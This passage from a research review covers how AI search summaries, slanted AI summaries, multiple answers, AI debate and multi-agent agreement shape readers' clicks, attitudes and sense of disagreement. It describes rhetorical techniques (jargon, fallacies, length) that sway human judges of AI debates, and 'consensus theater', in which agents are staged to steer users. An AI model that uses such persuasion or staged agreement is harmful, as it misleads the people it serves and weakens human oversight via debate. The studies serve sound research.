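To test whether the shorter advice was also worse, Melumad and Yun gave advice from the third experiment to 1,501 independent readers, who did not know how the writers had learned about the topic. The readers rated the advice based on AI answers as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

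These ratings show that other people could notice the difference. However, the advice came from the experiment that held the search engine constant, not the one that held the facts constant, so poorer information in the AI Overviews could account for some of the difference. The readers also judged how useful the advice seemed, not whether it was correct.

In another experiment, participants used a version of ChatGPT that offered live web links alongside its summaries. They still reported shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google results. Only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*. Melumad concludes that people who had already received a summary weren't motivated to look further into the sources.

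Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, is more optimistic in the same article. He thinks people who follow the links or check the facts would get some of the benefits of a web search, so they don't need to give up AI tools. This is plausible, but comparing participants who clicked with those who didn't could not confirm it, because those who clicked were probably more interested to begin with. A better test would require some participants to open the sources.

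Hedrih points out that participants received the same payment however good their advice was. People with little at stake may choose the quickest way to finish, and reading a summary is very quick. Later experiments produced the same results with topics that mattered personally to participants, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

### Tasks on which summaries do well

Other experiments have found benefits from AI summaries. Karell and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI-written summaries of historical events remembered the facts better than people who read human-written ones. Roitero and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers, who are paid to do small online tasks, to judge whether claims were true using either full web pages or AI summaries of those pages. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the group with summaries worked faster.

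These results need not conflict with Melumad and Yun's, because the studies made different comparisons. Both groups in the experiment by Karell and colleagues read a finished summary, so the result concerns how well the summary was written and does not show that a summary teaches more than a set of links. The crowd workers received a separate summary of each page, which left them much less to read. They still had to compare the pages and reach a verdict themselves, which a merged answer would have done for them.

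The tasks also required different kinds of knowledge. To do well on a memory test, people need to retain what a text states, which a clear summary makes easier. To judge a claim, they need only enough evidence to decide whether it is true. To write advice, they must choose what matters, explain it and apply it to someone else's situation. A reader might remember from a summary that tomatoes need full sun and still have little advice for a friend with a shady garden.

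All three results can therefore be true. They also fit the experiments on the Irish Potato Famine, in which separate documents helped most when students had to write an argument. Melumad herself recommends using an AI tool for quick factual questions.

Readers can gain these benefits without becoming more aware of disagreement among the sources. A reader could remember every fact in a summary that left out a dispute, and a crowd worker could reach the right verdict without recalling which page had argued against it.

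In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) had 30 people use a search engine for social science research both with and without an AI summary of the top five results. Ratings of workload, usefulness, satisfaction and confidence in decisions all leaned towards the version with the summary, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

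Schott and colleagues also checked ten such summaries against the search results. GPT-4o mini, the model they later used with participants, wrote the summaries. Three of the team judged five fully correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. Two summaries left out at least one result, despite instructions to mention every one. If summaries do make researchers slightly more confident, the extra confidence will not always be justified.

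### What happens when the AI answer is wrong

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to research and compare products using either an AI search tool or a traditional search engine. People with the AI tool finished faster and rated the experience more highly. When the tool's information was reliable, their decisions were about as accurate as those of people using traditional search.

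The researchers also included deliberately difficult items on which the AI tool gave incorrect facts, and accuracy on these fell significantly. Schott and colleagues, reviewing this and related work, attribute the problem to users who often don't verify a fluent answer and so trust it too much. Because the tasks had correct answers, this experiment is better evidence about calibration than Melumad and Yun's, in which people gave open-ended advice.

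An average can make this kind of failure look minor. Suppose, with invented figures, that people make the right decision 90% of the time when the AI answer is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong on one question in twenty, overall accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, to 88%. Accuracy falls by 40 points on the questions the AI gets wrong, and users have no indication of which questions those are.

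In traditional search results, a second page may contradict a wrong figure for a car's boot space and prompt people to check it. A single AI answer has no second page to contradict it, which would explain why people relied on the wrong answers, but comparing two whole search tools can't show that this was the cause.

Schott and colleagues also review a study by Kaiser and colleagues that shows a similar trade-off. People using chatbots completed search tasks faster and succeeded more often, but they visited significantly fewer primary sources. This would look like a clear improvement on a test that scores only the final answer, even though users had seen less of the evidence and were less likely to come across a source that disagreed.

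### How often people open the sources

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how often people open sources when they search for their own reasons, which experiments with assigned topics can't show. Their field experiment is the source of the 38% fall in clicks that Xu and colleagues cite. The 1,065 participants were US adults who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks in January and February 2026.

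The extension randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so knowing what the researchers had done could have affected only a few people's behaviour.

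Google produced an Overview, or would have produced one, for about 42% of searches. The table compares the first two groups.

| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an Overview to show | Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| With an Overview to show | Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| With an Overview at the top of the page | Clicks per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
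| With an Overview lower down | Clicks per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| With no Overview to show | Clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row serves as a check because the extension changed nothing on those pages. As expected, the two groups clicked about equally often there. Overviews did not lead people to search more often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, those with Overviews hidden made about 7.6 more clicks on the affected searches than the control group's average of 16.

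Overviews reduced clicks only when they were at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Moving them down might not restore the clicks, because Google may use lower positions for different kinds of questions. Clicks fell more among people over 37 and among those comfortable with AI tools.

In an updated account, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. Links inside the Overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks. They found no difference in how long people stayed on a site or how quickly they left it, although Google has argued that Overviews send websites better visitors.

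Agarwal and Sen also looked for a benefit to users and found none. At the end of the study, both groups gave average ratings of about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it. Trust in AI-generated information also hardly differed between the groups.

This is weaker evidence against Overviews than it may seem. The survey asked people to sum up two weeks of searching, most of which involved no Overview. Saving a few seconds on some questions might not change their opinion of Google. The survey also didn't test whether people found correct answers. The experiment measured none of the three reader outcomes, so it can't show whether people who saw fewer sources were less aware of disagreement.

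The AI Mode group clicked even less, averaging 0.36 clicks per search compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. They were also less satisfied, with ratings of around 3 out of 5. But many people in this group dropped out or installed other extensions to get ordinary results back. Those who remained probably liked AI Mode more than those who left, so the true average rating may be even lower.

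Not every study finds that Overviews reduce clicks. Schott and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Rolon-Merette and colleagues in which Overviews drew people's gaze but did not affect how often they clicked. The field experiment is better evidence about everyday behaviour because its participants were searching for things they wanted to know.

Earlier data from Pew Research Center point in the same direction. Pew analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a Google page with an AI summary, and in 15% of visits to one without. They clicked on a link within the summary in just 1% of the visits where one appeared, which is the most direct figure for how often readers of a merged answer go to the sources it cites.

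Google called Pew's method flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Pew's method does leave some room for error, because the researchers knew what people had searched for but not what Google had shown them, so they ran each search again to see whether a summary appeared. Pew also compared different searches, and those that trigger a summary might get fewer clicks even without one.

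The field experiment suggests that this second problem is small. When the extension hid the Overviews, people clicked almost as often in searches that would have shown one (0.61) as in other searches (0.66). The two studies' overall click rates differ by much more than that, partly because Agarwal and Sen excluded people who seldom used Google.

Few of these searchers compared several pages, even without an AI answer. In the field experiment, more than half of the affected searches ended without a click to another website when the Overviews were hidden. Searches with a click averaged only about 1.3 clicks. People may still have seen disagreement in the short extracts on the results page, or opened more pages in later searches on the same topic. But comparing AI answers with what a reader would learn from five open sources sets a demanding standard, since removing an Overview usually leaves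 someone with one page or none.

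## One-sided AI summaries on search pages about debated health topics

People can check a one-sided AI summary against the headlines and extracts around it without opening any links. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a summary sways people anyway. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who audited AI Overviews.) The team preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, and ran it with 2,004 US adults in April 2025.

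The researchers measured people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies. They did not measure perceived coherence, conflict awareness or confidence.

### The mock results pages

Each participant browsed one mock search results page about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same 12 results in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. For raw milk, one result linked drinking it in childhood to less asthma, another warned of E. coli and Salmonella, and a third explained state laws on selling it. The links did not work, and the web addresses were invented so that real sites' reputations would not affect the outcome.

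A control group of 396 people saw only these results. The other 1,608 also saw a summary of about 100 words at the top or in the middle of the page. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the 12 results. The researchers told it that the results contained claims on both sides, but asked it to highlight only the benefits or only the harms.

The raw milk summary framed around benefits covered digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrition, but left out bacteria. The one framed around harms covered bacteria, paralysis, kidney failure and bird flu, but left out the asthma research. Both summaries were one-sided, but the missing side appeared in four ordinary search results elsewhere on the page.

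Participants spent an average of about a minute and a half on the page, then answered questions on six-point scales. Their attitude score was the average of three ratings of the product or practice, from bad to good, harmful to beneficial, and foolish to wise. One question measured intentions, such as how likely they were to drink raw milk, and another measured support for a policy, such as restricting its sale.

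### Attitudes moved towards the summary

The table compares each kind of summary with the control page, combining the top and middle placements. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A plus sign means a shift towards the favourable view, and a minus sign means a shift towards the unfavourable one.

| Outcome | Benefit-framed summary | Harm-framed summary |
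|---|---|---|
| Attitude | d = +0.25 | d = −0.27 |
| Intention | d = +0.09 (not significant) | d = −0.21 |
| Policy support | d = +0.04 (not significant) | d = −0.23 |

The effects on attitudes are small, at about 0.4 points on the six-point scale in each direction. A randomly chosen person from the benefit group would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. But the gap between the two slants is about twice as large, with average attitudes of 3.81 after a benefit-framed summary and 3.05 after a harm-framed one. These averages fall on either side of the scale's midpoint of 3.5, although both groups were shown the same 12 results.

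These averages may understate the effect on people who read a summary, because about a quarter of those shown one either did not report noticing it or said they had skipped it.

Xu, Dash and colleagues report that the summaries shifted all three outcomes. They based this on a joint test, which can be significant even when only one of the two slants has an effect. For intentions and policy support, only the harm-framed summaries differed significantly from the control page. The researchers disclose that the joint test was a change from their preregistered plan.

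The experiment doesn't establish that warnings persuade people more than praise does. The difference in the size of the shifts between the two slants was not significant for intentions (p = .27) or policy support (p = .10). Participants found the harm-framed summaries somewhat more useful, but they trusted the two kinds about equally.

### Placement, familiarity and trust in AI

Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top had a small effect on attitudes, explaining about 0.4% of the variation in them (partial eta squared = .004). It had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. When each framing was analyzed separately, only harm-framed summaries had significantly more influence on attitudes at the top (d = −0.17). The difference for benefit-framed summaries (d = 0.10) could be due to chance.

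Search companies therefore can't count on removing a summary's influence by placing it lower on the page. When the summary was in the middle of the page, average attitudes were still well apart, at 3.74 after a summary of benefits and 3.17 after a summary of harms.

The attitudes and intentions of people who knew less about a topic shifted more towards benefit-framed summaries. Familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of harm-framed summaries. The first finding is plausible, since someone who already knows the arguments about fluoride has less to learn from a list of its benefits. It is also a little worrying, because people mostly search for things they don't know much about.

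Trust in AI had a broader influence. Among people who generally trusted AI to be accurate, benefit-framed summaries had more effect on attitudes and intentions, and harm-framed summaries had more effect on intentions and policy support. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to trust AI or to be familiar with raw milk, so other differences between people could explain both patterns. Participants also rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so reading a summary might have changed their ratings.

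### Persuasion by a slanted text

The experiment shows how a one-sided summary affects readers. Because the researchers chose the slant, it can't show how often real AI summaries are one-sided. Audits, such as the one of AI research reports, can address that question.

The paper does not describe a balanced AI summary. If one had moved attitudes towards the middle, or left them where the control page did, it would be clear that the slant caused the shifts. A balanced summary could also have been used to test this report's main question, which is whether merging conflicting sources into one text hides their disagreement even when the text gives both sides.

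There was also no human-written summary for comparison, so the results can't show whether people give AI text special weight. Older research suggests that one-sided summaries can influence readers even without that special weight. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) studied featured snippets, the boxed extracts from a single web page that Google placed above its results before AI Overviews existed. They recruited 182 people without strong views on school uniforms, intellectual property rights or whether obesity is a disease. Each person saw a snippet for or against, followed by evenly divided search results.

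Attitudes rose by an average of 0.55 points on a seven-point scale after a favourable snippet and fell by 0.28 after an unfavourable one, a difference of d = 0.70. The equivalent difference between the benefit-framed and harm-framed AI summaries was about d = 0.5. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Bink and colleagues excluded people with strong views and measured changes from an earlier answer. But a prominent one-sided extract from an ordinary web page can evidently sway people at least roughly as much as an AI summary.

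Repetition may explain part of the AI result. Xu, Dash and colleagues point out that the summaries contained no information missing from the control page, and that reading times did not differ significantly between the groups. But a page with a benefit-framed summary presented the arguments for raw milk twice, once in the results and once in the summary, and the arguments against it only once. The same arguments in a box with no AI label might have had the same effect.

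The paper does not describe asking participants whether they thought the results conflicted, which is its most important omission for the question of disagreement. Someone who moved towards the summary's position may have missed the four opposing results, or may have read them and decided that the summary settled the dispute. In the snippet experiment, one participant said of the obesity results, "I see that this is a two sided argument", so at least some readers notice disagreement below a one-sided box. Bink and colleagues quote such comments but do not count them.

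Asking about disagreement would have been worthwhile because a summary can change how divided a debate appears. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, had 144 people read simulated social media threads. AI summaries of the main narratives made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and readers then changed their opinions less. Percentages showing how many commenters agreed pushed readers further towards the majority than the comments alone did. Measuring only opinions would not have shown that the summaries gave readers a mistaken impression of the debate.

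A one-sided summary can be right. Public health agencies warn against drinking raw milk, for example, so giving its benefits equal space would be false balance. The main analysis pools all four topics, so it can't show whether people resisted a slanted summary better when the evidence was against it. The researchers told participants afterwards if their page had contained false claims.

The experiment also measured attitudes only once, right after participants viewed a single page. People doing their own searches could open the results, though they seldom do when an Overview is at the top. The wording of their questions may slant the summary, as it did in the reports on bottled water, and they may even prefer a slanted one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), in which 7,434 people rated AI responses to political issues, treats the drop in approval from one-sided to balanced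 responses as a measure of how tempted people would be to switch to a model whose responses match their views.

### When a summary and its sources visibly clash

A summary of product reviews can contradict the reviews that a shopper reads next. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such contradictions in a preregistered experiment with 278 US adults. Participants imagined buying four Amazon products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they saw the description first, then an AI summary and four customer reviews, in either order. After each of these three steps, they rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales.

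The researchers made a positive and a negative version of each summary by reversing the judgements in Amazon's own summaries. For example, the camera's autofocus was "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other. The reviews were real and either all favourable or all unfavourable. Each participant saw each combination of summary and reviews once, so the two agreed for two products and disagreed for the other two.

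The summaries shifted attitudes by an average of 0.64 points in the direction of their verdict. When a summary and the reviews conflicted, however, participants moved more towards the reviews. In the health experiment, a summary swayed people despite contrary results on the same page, but those results were evenly divided, so it could tip the balance. Here, all four reviews opposed the summary. The reviews also came from people who had used the product, while the health results came from invented websites.

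Reading order mattered much more than placement had on the health pages. A summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when participants read it before the reviews and by about 0.4 when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether participants read them first or second. Much of the difference between the two experiments probably arises because Wang and colleagues controlled what people read first, whereas someone looking at a whole results page can start in the middle.

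Participants were not fully aware of the summaries' influence. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but in about 28% of cases it changed their ratings more than the reviews did. Asking people whether a summary swayed them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their opinions before and after they read it.

After each product, participants could also answer an open question about whether they had all the information they needed. The researchers sorted the answers into yes and no. The share of yes answers was 89.3% when the summary and reviews agreed and 80.6% when they clashed.

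The same people judged both agreeing and conflicting sources, so the drop suggests that visible conflict makes some of them want more evidence. This fits the theory that a contradiction prompts readers to consider who is speaking and why. But the change was modest. The share who wanted more information rose from 10.7% to 19.4%, so about four in five still felt they had enough to decide when the two sources contradicted each other.

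The drop also depended on which source was negative. People were significantly less likely to feel informed when a negative summary accompanied positive reviews, in either order, than when both sources were negative. A positive summary with negative reviews made no significant difference. Perhaps four bad reviews are enough to put someone off a dog leash regardless of the summary. If so, conflicting sources make people want more evidence mainly when the conflict leaves them undecided.

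This evidence is weaker than the experiment's main results because the question was optional and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. The evidence comes closest to measuring confidence, since people who want more information are presumably less sure, but participants did not rate their confidence or say whether they had noticed a conflict. A summary that contradicts every review beside it may also look wrong, so some people may have doubted the AI without concluding that customers disagreed.

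Participants who had read positive reviews wanted to see negative ones, and vice versa. Others asked for the distribution of star ratings, which would have shown how divided the customers were.

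## Showing readers several answers instead of one

A system can make disagreement visible by giving readers more than one answer. It can show two replies to the same question, have two AI advisers argue opposite sides, or let several AI agents comment in turn. Each approach leaves readers to do some of the comparing that a merged answer does for them. But readers may then see doubt where there is little, or mistake several answers from one model for independent confirmation.

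### How two answers from one model differ

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) studied this with ChatGPT 3.5 in *One vs. Many*. They asked it 20 questions that people often get wrong, then repeated each question, reworded it, or asked whether the answer was correct. They compared 60 pairs of replies, which could differ in five ways.

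| Type of inconsistency | What differs between the two replies |
|---|---|
| Main answer | The answer itself and all the supporting details |
| Detail volume | One reply gives more supporting details |
| Detail content | The replies give equally many details, but different ones |
| Detail expansion | Both give the same details, but one explains some of them further |
| Paraphrasing | Only the wording |

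Paraphrasing was the most common type of difference between answers. Only a difference in the main answer always gives the reader two claims that can't both be right. Even that difference shows the model's uncertainty and may not reflect a dispute among sources. A model that relies on one mistaken page may also give the same wrong answer every time.

### Why two passages worked better than three

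Lee and colleagues recruited 252 people in the US and UK and asked them which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. In a pilot, only about 20% knew or guessed that it was the UK. Participants then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant called Infomigo. Some passages correctly named the UK and others named Germany, with similar supporting details about universities and research institutes.

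People who read conflicting passages rated the AI's ability about 0.16 standard deviations lower than people whose passages agreed. Their comprehension was similar, but it was about 0.13 standard deviations higher after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as how many of the passages were correct.

The name "comprehension" is slightly misleading. The measure was the share of three questions that people answered correctly, and it seems to have rewarded the true answer. Someone who perfectly understood a passage that wrongly gave Germany as the answer would then lose a mark, so part of the gain may be in accuracy rather than understanding. But conflict also improved scores on a question about a supporting detail, which suggests that people read more closely.

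Lee and colleagues resampled their data to estimate the results for an AI that was right anywhere from 50% to 98% of the time. Across that range, people who read two passages understood more than those who read one, and people who read three understood less. Lee and colleagues suggest that three passages were too much to compare carefully, so people chose the answer that appeared most often. One participant wrote, "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages."

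The researchers recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time, and two when it is less reliable. They also counted how many people switched from their first answer to the one that most of the passages supported, and the result is another reason for this caution.

| Passages | People who switched to a correct answer | People who switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
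| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the majority was right or wrong. This reluctance helps when the AI is often wrong, but when the AI is usually right, people lose more correct answers than they gain.

These groups are small, and the experiment used only one question. Lee and colleagues also asked people whether they had noticed inconsistencies, and the comments show that many had. But the main analysis covers perceived ability and comprehension, and the experiment didn't measure perceived coherence.

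### Contradictions inside a single explanation

An AI answer can also contradict itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied this as part of a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The researchers varied whether the AI explained its answer and whether it linked to sources. Linking to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers.

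Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without source links, an explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect.

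Even so, people accepted these self-contradicting answers about seven times in ten. The contradictions were short and needed no specialist knowledge, so readers would probably miss more of them in a long report. Nineteen participants commented that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, but the experiment did not directly test whether people noticed conflicts.

Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the remaining nine in other ways. None of the correct answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would also put people off a correct answer, though the Nobel experiment suggests that it might.

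### A debate compared with a single adviser

A conflict is hard to miss when two advisers argue about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, using claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

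In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the other 448, a single copy argued for a side the researchers had assigned at random, so it was right only about half the time. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after the sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | One adviser: before | One adviser: after |
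|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |

Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and their 4.7-point advantage with debate was not statistically significant (p = .2).

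Much of the benefit for mainstream judges came from keeping judgements that were already correct. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Sceptical judges showed no clear difference on this measure.

The experiment also measured calibration, which few studies of this subject do. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, where 0 is perfect. Judges scored 0.231 after hearing a debate and 0.335 after hearing a single adviser. Someone who answered every question with 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that with debate and worse with one adviser. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

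Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often that adviser was wrong. Based on the session counts, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. If people responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would do better with it than with debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. A single answer may therefore leave more people with the truth on questions that AI systems usually answer correctly. Debate is more useful where the system is close to guessing or where someone has slanted it.

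### When the better-presented side wins

Debate can expose a false claim only if judges respond to the evidence more than to the style of the argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people. (This is a different team from the Liu team that developed ConflictScore.) Each person read an AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect.

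In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. They used four techniques:

- returning to a piece of information that the reader had met early on
- logical fallacies
- professional-sounding jargon
- extra length

Both sides still drew on the same story. These techniques moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own. The average may also overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one AI judge in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

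Speaking order seemed to matter more. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and the order was fixed within each, so the two in which that side spoke first may have been easier to solve.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues conclude that showing users competing arguments would not necessarily protect them from persuasion. A merged answer that presents two sides has the same problem, since the system has to put one side first and allot space to each.

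Only about 30% of people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified which side was using one of the techniques. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were also right more often, 77% of the time compared with 46% for others. Careful readers may do better in general, so neither result proves that a warning or a checklist would help.

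### When several AI agents agree

Some systems now use several AI agents to answer one question and can show users each agent's conclusion. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) examined how agreement among such agents affects people. In the study, 127 people in the UK and US discussed a factual statement and a value judgement in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence in it before the chat and after each of four rounds.

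Some participants chatted with three agents that disagreed with them throughout. A second group had two agents that agreed with them and one that disagreed. A third group started the same way, but the two agents that agreed switched to disagreeing in the third and fourth rounds.

On factual statements, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them. Their confidence also rose quickly, and halfway through it had risen about 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations more than in the group with a lone dissenter. When the agents came to agree one at a time, confidence rose later but ended well above that of the lone-dissenter group. The effects were smaller and less consistent on value judgements.

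Strikingly, people who met unanimous opposition became more confident. They presumably adopted the agents' view and took the agreement as evidence for it. But they also heard more arguments against their original opinion than people with two agents on their side, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of agreement from the effect of hearing more arguments. It also measured confidence but not calibration.

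Agreement is good evidence only if the advisers are independent. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely. If their mistakes are independent, an answer that all three give is right about 98% of the time. If they are copies that always agree, it is right only 80% of the time. A user would see the same three matching answers in both cases.

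Agreement among agents that run on the same model and read the same web pages adds little independent evidence. The same is true of ten cited pages that all repeat one press release. A display such as "three of three agents agree" can therefore raise readers' confidence much more than the evidence warrants. Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which a company or political group stages agreement among agents to steer users.

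They propose showing users whether agents share tools, memory or sources, and pointing out when several agents rely on the same evidence. Some participants were already looking for such signs, dismissing supportive agents as "yes-men" or suspecting coordination when the agents repeated themselves, and some then held their original view more firmly. Crude displays of consensus may therefore harden suspicious users' original views while making other users too sure.

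### False balance on settled questions

Showing two sides can create false balance when nearly all experts are on one side. Northwestern University (2022) calls this "bothsidesism" in journalism, and the standard example is a climate scientist debating someone who denies that humans are warming the planet. Readers of such a report may know about the disagreement but overestimate its size.

A writer could present both sides and also state how many experts support each. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested whether this gives readers an accurate sense of expert consensus. In one experiment, 393 people read one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. Two of the statements had strong support. For example, 93% of the panel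 agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2% disagreed. The panel was split on the other two, including one about the effect of a higher minimum wage on jobs.

Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. The comments made people perceive much less agreement on the statements that nearly all the economists supported. People who read them were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough on these statements to guide government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the divided statements. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments did not significantly affect perceived agreement.

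Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics liked, disliked or had mixed feelings about each film, and estimated its overall score on a review website. Those who also read the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between acclaimed and mediocre films. The effect was modest in two versions (d = 0.29 and 0.35) and larger (d = 0.59) in a third, in which people had to rate each excerpt. Ordinary readers may pay more attention to a vivid comment than to a percentage, so the effect could be larger outside the laboratory.

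Koehler suggests three possible reasons. People may give too much weight to a comment from a tiny minority. Two opposing comments may make them think opinion is evenly split. Or the conflict may create a general feeling of uncertainty that affects their view of the experts. An AI answer that quotes one supporter and one opponent could have any of these effects, even if it also gives accurate figures.

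### Whether stating the weight of evidence solves the problem

Imundo and Rapp's (2022) results are more hopeful than Koehler's. In three studies on climate change, they found that arguments against the consensus made people think that experts agreed less, even when the researchers paired those arguments with the consensus view, and whether or not the person making them was an expert. But people who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop.

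That statement may have worked when Koehler's percentages did not because it came after the opposing arguments and told readers directly how to interpret them, whereas Koehler's participants had to draw their own conclusion from a table. Prior knowledge could also explain the difference, since many people have heard that climate scientists agree but few know what economists think about carbon taxes. No experiment has compared these explanations, so it is too early to assume that any accurate figure would work.

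Simply giving the majority more speakers does not appear to work. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) ran three preregistered experiments with 887 people, mostly German university students. Participants watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against a fictitious disease. The discussion had either three supporters of the scientific view and three deniers, or five supporters and one denier.

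The larger majority did not reliably reduce the damage that deniers did to people's attitudes or their intention to get vaccinated, even when all the guests spoke. About 80% of participants correctly remembered how many supporters took part, and the result was the same when the analysis included only people who remembered the discussion correctly. An AI answer that lists five sources for one view and one for the other could likewise fail to reduce the minority view's influence on readers.

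In the second experiment, a short explanation of false balance before the discussion reduced the damage to attitudes, confidence in the vaccine and intention to get vaccinated. In the third, it helped with confidence and intention, but its effect on attitudes was not significant. The significant benefits were small, accounting for roughly 2% to 4% of the variation. The explanation did not identify the coming discussion as unbalanced, so viewers had to work that out themselves. An AI answer could state which of the views it presents have less support.

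Rebuttals had a larger effect than the warning in both experiments. People's attitudes, confidence and intentions were harmed less when a supporter answered the denier's claims than when the supporters stayed silent. Explaining why a claim is wrong may therefore help more than saying how many people reject it, though doing both is better if there is room.

This may also be why the COVID-19 debates improved accuracy even though they gave the false side of every claim as much time as the true side, which looks like false balance. The AI advisers could answer each other's arguments, whereas the two economists' comments in Koehler's experiment appeared side by side. The studies also measured different things, and people can judge a claim correctly while still underestimating how many experts agree with that judgment.

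Repeating a false claim, even to rebut it, risks making it seem truer. In an experiment at the Australian National University (ANU), more than 90% of participants endorsed climate science, but climate-sceptic claims still seemed truer to them when repeated. According to ANU's *‘Fuel to the fire’*, this happened even when people could later identify which side a claim supported. Repetition also made claims that matched the science seem truer. An answer about a settled question could therefore state the well-supported view more than once and mention the dissenting claim only once, with the reason experts reject it in the same sentence.

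## Citations, length and uncertainty labels as grounds for confidence

Readers who can't see that an answer's sources disagree have to judge it by other features, such as how easy it is to read, how long it is, how sure it sounds and which pages it links to. An answer can seem good in all these ways whether or not its sources agree.

### Text that is easy to read

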